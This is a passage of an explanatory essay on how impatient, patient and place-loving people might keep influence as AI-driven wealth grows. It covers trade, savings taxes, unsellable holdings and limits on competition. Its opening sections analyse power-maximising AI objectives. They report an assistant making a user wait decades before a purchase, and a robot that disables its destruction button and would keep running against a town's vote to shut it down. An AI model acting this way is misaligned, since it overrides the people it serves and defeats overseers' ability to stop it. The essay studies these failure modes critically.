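log₂(8 × 0.96²ʲ).

She still has about 1.8 bits if the trip is ten years away. Suppose the assistant cares about her power in later years almost as much as her power today. Each extra year of delay then replaces a year without choices after the trip with a year of choices before it. The delay is worthwhile as long as her power at the start of the wait is above zero, which is true for waits of up to about 25 years. So the assistant tells her she can travel in 25 years.

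The more options she has for spending her money, the longer the assistant would make her wait before spending any of it. With a thousand possible trips instead of eight, the same calculation would give a wait of about 84 years, ignoring the chance that she dies first.

The delay comes mainly from the assistant's patience, which the designer sets separately from Nadia's. If the assistant cared only about her power today, it would book the trip at once, because any delay makes her options worth less. Giving it an accurate estimate of her impatience shortens the wait but does not remove it. Real purchases would cause less conflict than this one, since most people still have many options after buying dinner. The assistant would mostly resist large purchases that she could not undo.

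Heitzig and Potham found a milder form of the same mechanism. Their robot sometimes asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible, both to catch mistakes and because the delay lets the person keep the power to decide for longer. In an example where the person makes errors 10 percent of the time and discounts each step by 1 percent, the robot asks once before it acts. By the same formula, it would obey immediately if the person discounted each step by more than about 6 percent. In that example, though, the robot's objective counts only the person's present power, so it has no reason to save options for later.

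They also expected the robot to withhold the means of self-harm from someone who would probably use them, because the harm would leave her with less power later. Nadia would also have less power later if she spent all her money. An assistant that looks only at Nadia's future options cannot tell a wonderful trip from an accident that removes just as many of them.

The 2026 paper suggests two changes that would help. One is to let the AI learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly. If the assistant thinks all eight trips are equally likely, it still makes Nadia wait about 25 years. If it is 90 percent sure that she wants to go to Lisbon, the wait falls to a little over a year, and at 99 percent it falls to about six weeks. But this requires the AI to guess what people want, which Heitzig and Potham had hoped to avoid because human goals change and are hard to identify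 from behaviour.

The other change is to use power as a limit instead of a goal. The AI would help its user with whatever she wanted, provided that total human power did not fall in the long run. This limit would still block Nadia's trip if it applied to her alone, but would usually allow it if it applied to a large population. If a thousand other people had 3 bits each, a lasting gain of about 0.01 bits apiece would make up for her loss.

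Samuel's town might have more trouble than Nadia, because it may decide to manage without the AI. Heitzig and Potham found that their robot would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently end its help to people. In one example, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot allowed pausing only if it expected the person to use the button less than about one time in eleven. If the townspeople voted to shut down such an AI for good so that they could govern themselves, it would count the options they were about to lose and keep itself running, so it would not be corrigible by the original definition.

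## Is a smaller share a loss to these people, and what could protect them?

Nadia can give up nearly all her influence over the future and still be better off. Suppose she owns a claim that will pay $1 million in a hundred years. At her discount rate of 4 percent, the claim is worth about $20,000 to her today. Conrad's rate is 1 percent, so it is worth about $370,000 to him. If he buys it for $100,000, he pays far less than it is worth to him, and she gets five times what it was worth to her, which she can spend in years she cares about.

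Nadia's dinners and trips are exchanges of the same kind, since each time she gives up some later influence for something she wants more. Anyone who says she has lost is judging her life by Conrad's discount rate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people with different values might share the future, raises the possibility that trade could give patient people control much faster than saving alone. Nadia's share would then collapse sooner, but she would have received something in return.

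This argument works for influence over the distant future, but money saved for that purpose can be spent at any time. Conrad could use what he has saved for the year 2200 to outbid Nadia next spring. In fifty years, when she may well still be alive, her share of their combined wealth will already have fallen a long way.

The argument also doesn't cover Ingrid, who cares about her valley in the year 3000 as much as she does today. No present luxury would make up for losing the valley's future. A smaller share is a loss to her if it ever affects the valley.

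### Ten acres or one

Suppose a district has 100 acres, all for rent, and everyone there spends a fifth of their income on renting land. A tenant with 10 percent of the district's income gets 10 acres. If her share falls to 1 percent, she gets 1 acre, no matter how much her income has grown.

Suppose the district's total income is $10 million a year. Total rent is then $2 million, or $20,000 an acre, and the tenant spends $200,000 of her $1 million income to rent 10 acres. If AI multiplies the district's income by 100 and hers by 10, she can buy far more dinners and flights than before. But an acre now rents for $2 million, so a fifth of her $10 million income rents only one acre.

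If Ingrid owns her 10 acres, she doesn't have to outbid anyone to keep them, but she could still lose them. A property tax of a tenth of the rental value would rise from $20,000 to $2 million a year, and on an ordinary salary she would have to rent out or sell some of the land to pay it. Keeping all 10 acres would also mean turning down a great deal of money, which only someone who wants the land itself would do. An owner who treated the land's $20 million rental value as income and, like everybody else, spent a fifth of her income on land would keep 2 acres and rent out the other 8.

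The same arithmetic applies to anything people cannot make more of, such as a beach or an hour of a particular teacher's time. It applies even more strongly to goods people want in order to have more than others. Cheap food helps Nadia get a good dinner, but whether she gets the best table in town depends only on her wealth relative to other diners.

How much competition Ingrid faces depends on what other people want. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the host suggested that people have little reason to fight if each cares only about their own neighbourhood and those neighbourhoods are far apart. Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, agreed that this describes his relationship with most people in the world, but pointed out that everyone shares one environment and wants to do different things to it. Conrad could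 dry up the valley's river by using the water upstream, even if he left the valley's land alone.

### Who would enforce Ingrid's rights?

Ingrid's ownership protects her only if other people respect it or someone makes them. In ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith responded to the common claim that economic competition serves people's needs. He said the claim already assumes limits on violence, and that markets serve people in proportion to their wealth. If humans came to own much less, the economy could largely stop serving their needs even while markets worked as they should.

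Assadi gave Hear This Idea a historical example of people who lost their land as their relative strength declined. On one popular account, farming spread because it produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering. Farming communities grew faster and could then outfight their neighbours, although farmers had more infectious disease and in several ways worse lives. If this is right, hunter-gatherers lost most of their land even though they had not become worse at hunting. Some survived on islands that farmers could not easily reach, perhaps including the Andaman Islands. Nobody left a record of the choices involved, and Assadi offered the account only as a plausible big picture.

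Greater wealth might make such conquests less tempting. In another of Assadi's examples, a person can attack someone equally rich, with a 60 percent chance of taking everything they own and a 40 percent chance of being killed. If each has $1,000, winning might mean having enough to eat, but if each has $1 billion, a second billion hardly improves the winner's life, so attacking is no longer worth the risk.

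This should reassure Ingrid about most of her neighbours, but less about Conrad. If he values every dollar equally and his AI would carry on without him, he would prefer a 60 percent chance of doubling his fortune to keeping what he has. The example also assumes that the two sides are equally strong. Assadi noted that a rich country might still start a war it cannot lose, as when the United States invaded Iraq with no risk of Iraqi tanks reaching Washington. As Ingrid's share shrinks, attacking her also becomes less risky.

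Conrad depends on secure property too, so if the same courts protect his portfolio and her valley, he has a reason to defend those courts. He loses that reason if he can protect himself with private machines or get special rules for the largest owners.

### Would they wish they had kept more?

Nadia's sale to Conrad leaves her better off by her current standards. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term much more weight. Christiano replied that he did worry about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up.

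There is some reason to expect people to change in this direction. Christiano observed in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that people's concern for others seems to widen fairly reliably as they meet their basic needs and consider more arguments.

Nadia could also come to want more influence over the future without changing her values. Suppose that when she already spends *x* dollars a year on herself, an extra dollar spent on herself is worth 1/*x* to her, while an extra dollar for the far future is always worth one millionth. With an income of $100,000, she would spend everything on herself. The two uses become equally valuable once she spends $1 million a year on herself, so she would put any income above that toward the future. With an income of $10 million, that would be nine tenths of it. If she had sold her long-term claims while she was poorer, she would now want to buy them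 back, probably at a much higher price.

Forethought accepts the logic of this argument but doubts that it predicts what most rich people will do. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. People can keep wanting more for themselves, and technology may create new desires.

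It is also hard to predict where reflection would lead. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles they would be far apart. After reflecting, Nadia might decide that she was right to discount the future. She might also ignore what she would conclude on reflection, just as someone might buy their partner a birthday present while suspecting that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money differently.

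Patient people can have regrets too. Conrad may realise at eighty that he kept postponing a life he would have enjoyed, and he can't use his fortune to get those years back.

The risk of regret therefore gives Nadia a reason to keep some influence in reserve, but not to live as Conrad does. If each of them starts with $1 million, she could set aside $50,000 and spend the rest as she likes. As long as she leaves the reserve alone and earns the same return as Conrad, it will never be worth less than a twentieth of his fortune. Such a small reserve would be worth keeping if she thinks there is a fair chance she will come to care about the distant future.

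### Trading a galaxy for a valley

Trade is the least forceful way to protect someone with a small share, because people who want different things can often both gain from it. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord compared it to two children who would each prefer the other's packed lunch. People with different moral views can likewise make a trade that each thinks better satisfies their own view. Forethought lists several differences that could still support trade in a technologically advanced society, including how much people value particular places and how soon they want things.

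Suppose there are only two things to own, Ingrid's valley and a distant galaxy, and people can own fractions of each. Ingrid values the whole valley at 100 points and the whole galaxy at 1, and Conrad values them the other way around. If each starts with half of both, each has 50.5 points. If she trades her half of the galaxy for his half of the valley, each has 100.

The trade can work even when she owns very little. Suppose she owns 1 percent of the valley and 1 percent of the galaxy, and Conrad owns the rest. Her share of the galaxy is worth 1 point to him and his share of the valley only 0.99, so he is willing to swap. The swap raises her total from about 1 point to 100.

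But her share can become too small to buy the whole valley. If she owns half a percent of both the galaxy and the valley, her piece of the galaxy buys only about half the valley. If she owns a tenth of a percent, it buys about a tenth. The less Conrad wants the valley, the smaller the share she needs to buy it, so she would be safer if he valued it at a thousandth of a point.

Trade does little for people who want the same thing in incompatible ways. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship is important but worship different gods. Either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Similarly, Ingrid might reach a deal more easily with Conrad than with someone who loves her valley but wants to build a shrine on every hill. Her neighbour, who objects to expansion anywhere, is in the hardest position, because she would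 have to pay the expanders for every galaxy they agreed to leave alone.

Samuel can use trade to protect the conditions for what he values. The town across the river might promise never to fund candidates in his town's elections in return for his town's rights to some distant resource. His council would still have to do the governing itself.

Any such deal also depends on people keeping their promises. The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) describes a vegetarian who agrees to donate to another person's charity if that person stops eating meat. Each has to trust the other to keep doing something that is hard to check. Nadia can largely avoid this problem because she wants to be paid at once, but Ingrid needs a promise about her valley that will last for centuries.

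Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts far more reliable and very cheap to arrange. Carlsmith, however, told ForeCast that it is not at all obvious that lasting, stable commitments will be technically possible, especially if people make them before technology has reached its limits.

Reliable commitments would also make threats more effective. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can commit to mistreating many of them unless he gives her resources. Bob would think the threat had made the world worse, whether or not he gives in. Conrad could likewise threaten the valley Ingrid loves. A law against such threats would help, but Forethought was unsure whether people with different values would all accept one or whether it would last.

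### Taxing savers or simply stopping them

Christiano suggested that a majority could win back what it loses to people who care more about the long term, for example by taxing savers. If Conrad has logarithmic utility, he spends 1 percent of his wealth each year whatever his after-tax return. Nadia spends 4 percent, so a yearly tax of 3 percent on Conrad's wealth, but not on hers, would slow its growth to match hers at any rate of return.

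Undoing the loss in a single step would require a much larger tax. In Christiano's example, the majority saves only a tenth of what it has, so it would have to tax away about nine tenths of the minority's savings to bring the minority back to 1 percent of long-run influence. Few owners would accept that without protest, and many would move their wealth elsewhere before the law took effect.

A tax on saving also falls on people whom Nadia and Ingrid might want to protect, such as the trustee who saves to keep the valley's meadows mown. Lawmakers could exempt small funds, but Conrad's AI could divide his fortune among a million of them. If lawmakers exempted funds for meadows instead, he would buy some meadows to qualify. An honest tax authority with equally capable AI might keep up with him, as long as voters kept supporting it.

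Christiano also pointed out that a large coalition can stop a dangerous minority without having to match its moves. Earlier, in *Why might the future be good?*, he had mentioned joining with others to halt a rival's expansion instead of racing. This suits Nadia, who can vote for a law against buying elections without giving up any dinners, whereas copying Conrad would mean living like him.

A majority may still fail to stop a minority willing to destroy what everyone else values. In one of Christiano's examples, 99 percent of agents share one set of values and 1 percent hold another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority has no way to copy this strategy. He had no strong view on how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal. He also thought that groups with simple, explicit aims might find it easier to act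 together. A thousand accumulators who all want higher returns may therefore agree on a plan sooner than Nadia, Ingrid and Samuel, who would first have to agree on what to protect.

The majority could also harm Ingrid. Forethought warns that under majority rule, people might ban things they care little about but a minority values highly. Voters who want cheap water could flood her valley for a reservoir, even if Conrad had no part in it.

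### Holdings that nobody can sell

Another protection is to give people something they can neither sell nor lose. Votes already work like this in many countries. Nadia cannot lawfully sell hers to Conrad, and she will have as many votes as he does even if he becomes a million times richer. Her vote protects her only while elections decide important questions and money does not determine the results.

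Doing the same with wealth is harder. Suppose the law gives every citizen a holding in a common fund and forbids anyone to sell it. To keep its share of total wealth, the fund must grow as fast as Conrad's fortune. If it earns the same return as he does, it can pay out only 1 percent a year, because that is all he spends. A holding of $1 million would pay Nadia $10,000 in the first year, but she would rather spend $40,000. If the fund paid out $40,000 on each $1 million, its share would shrink just as her own savings do.

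The rule would therefore preserve Nadia's share by making her as patient as Conrad with that part of her wealth. By her own standards this is a drawback, though she might accept it to protect herself against wages disappearing or later regret. She would also have a reason to get around the rule, for instance by promising a lender all her future payments in return for cash today.

An unsellable holding suits Ingrid much better, because she never wanted to sell the valley. A permanent trust would protect it from her creditors, from a year when she could not pay her taxes, and from heirs who would prefer the money. But it would bind descendants who had good reasons to leave, and a later government could still dissolve the trust or take the land by compulsory purchase.

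The ban on sales should cover her home but not her distant claims, since she may need to trade those to protect what she loves. In the earlier example, she could acquire the valley only because she was free to give up her piece of the galaxy.

### Limits on competition

Trade and taxes work best with rivals who want wealth for what they can do with it. They may fail against an agent that values power or growth for its own sake, like the locusts described earlier. Carlsmith told ForeCast that there are two ways to respond to such an agent if it would outgrow everyone else once it had enough power, and if everyone else would consider what it took wasted. Others can prevent anyone from creating it, or they can keep it from getting that much power. A ban on building AIs that value power for its own sake would be an example of the first response, and a cap on how fast anyone may settle new territory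 would be an example of the second.

Some people object that competition should continue because it has served humanity well. Carlsmith answered by imagining small fish that create bigger fish, which then eat them. A middle-sized fish can be glad that this process created it and still have every reason not to create a bigger one. He also thought history offers too little evidence about which societies win in the long run. Liberal countries have done well for a couple of centuries, but that is a short time, and the record covers only a few political systems.

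The more easily the dangerous agents arise, the more control such limits need. If only a few large projects could create one, inspectors could watch those projects. But selection happens wherever things vary and some variants spread faster, including among companies, ideas and copies of an AI. Carlsmith said the most pessimistic people think stopping all selection would take totalitarian control at every level of society, but he did not think anyone needed to go that far. Existing economies allow many kinds of competition and restrict a few, and doing the same more carefully might be enough.

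Even so, the restrictions that might be necessary disturbed Carlsmith. A civilisation that ended competition could get stuck with the institutions it had at the time, because nothing would push them to improve or hold them to account. It could also preserve its moral mistakes. He considered present-day morality incoherent and badly applied, and he wanted people to stay open to uncomfortable lessons. He also came to regret the word "locust", because it suggested an enemy to exclude, and he wanted bargains to include everyone if possible.

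He still wanted some limits because he thought unrestricted competition might eliminate joy, beauty and love wherever they did not help anyone win. He favored a middle course between leaving the future unguided and fixing it in place. That position is vague, but people can judge a particular limit by how much it protects and how much power it gives its enforcers.

Ingrid needs only a boundary around one valley, which a fairly weak authority could defend if nobody much stronger wanted to cross it. Nadia would benefit from a rule that fortunes cannot buy votes or courts. Nadia's neighbours may find both protections easy to accept. Ingrid's neighbour needs far more, because she wants nobody anywhere to settle untouched land. An authority that could enforce this would have to watch every launch and probably every advanced AI, and it would also be strong enough to take Ingrid's valley. Samuel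 has a further reason to worry, because his town could no longer make any decision that the authority made for the whole world.

### What people have to agree on early

A ban on creating power-seeking agents has to be in place before any such agent is strong enough to refuse it, because after that the agent would have no reason to accept it. Carlsmith noted that those who want to use resources for something else already have a weaker bargaining position against rivals that don't mind burning those resources. Waiting until the rivals are also richer would weaken that position further.

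Taxes on large fortunes and laws against buying elections can come later, but they too depend on a majority that can still enforce them. As in the earlier examples, impatient people who start with 99 percent of the wealth might keep their lead for about 150 years. That would fall to about a decade if the return is 50 percent and they spend all of it while their rivals reinvest everything. They may lose the ability to pass such laws well before they lose their lead, since Conrad doesn't need half the world's wealth to influence an election. A constitution that makes the laws hard to repeal would help for a while after the majority has lost its lead.

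A rule against selling the valley has to be in place before anyone sells it. How soon it is needed depends less on Conrad's share of wealth than on how soon Ingrid's family has a bad year or an heir who would rather live in the city.

Trade can start later, because both sides gain from each deal when they make it. But Ingrid must still have something to offer, and she can buy less protection as her share shrinks. Forethought adds that a bargain's outcome depends on each side's power, what happens if they fail to agree, and how rich they already are. Many people today might happily give up a claim on a distant galaxy for a comfortable life, but once they have that life, they may want as many galaxies as they can get. Promises about Ingrid's valley could therefore be cheapest now, if she can find a way to make them last.

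Early agreements are also risky, because people would make them before thinking much about what they want. A treaty could set aside the valley for a century and then let its residents reconsider and decide whether to renew it. But this would protect them only if the stronger side still had to honour their choice.

Nadia is unlikely to lead a campaign for these safeguards. One that would save her $1 million a century from now is worth only about $20,000 to her today, and campaigning would take up evenings she may prefer to spend at dinner. She has more reason to support rules that protect her within her lifetime, such as limits on Conrad's spending in the next election.
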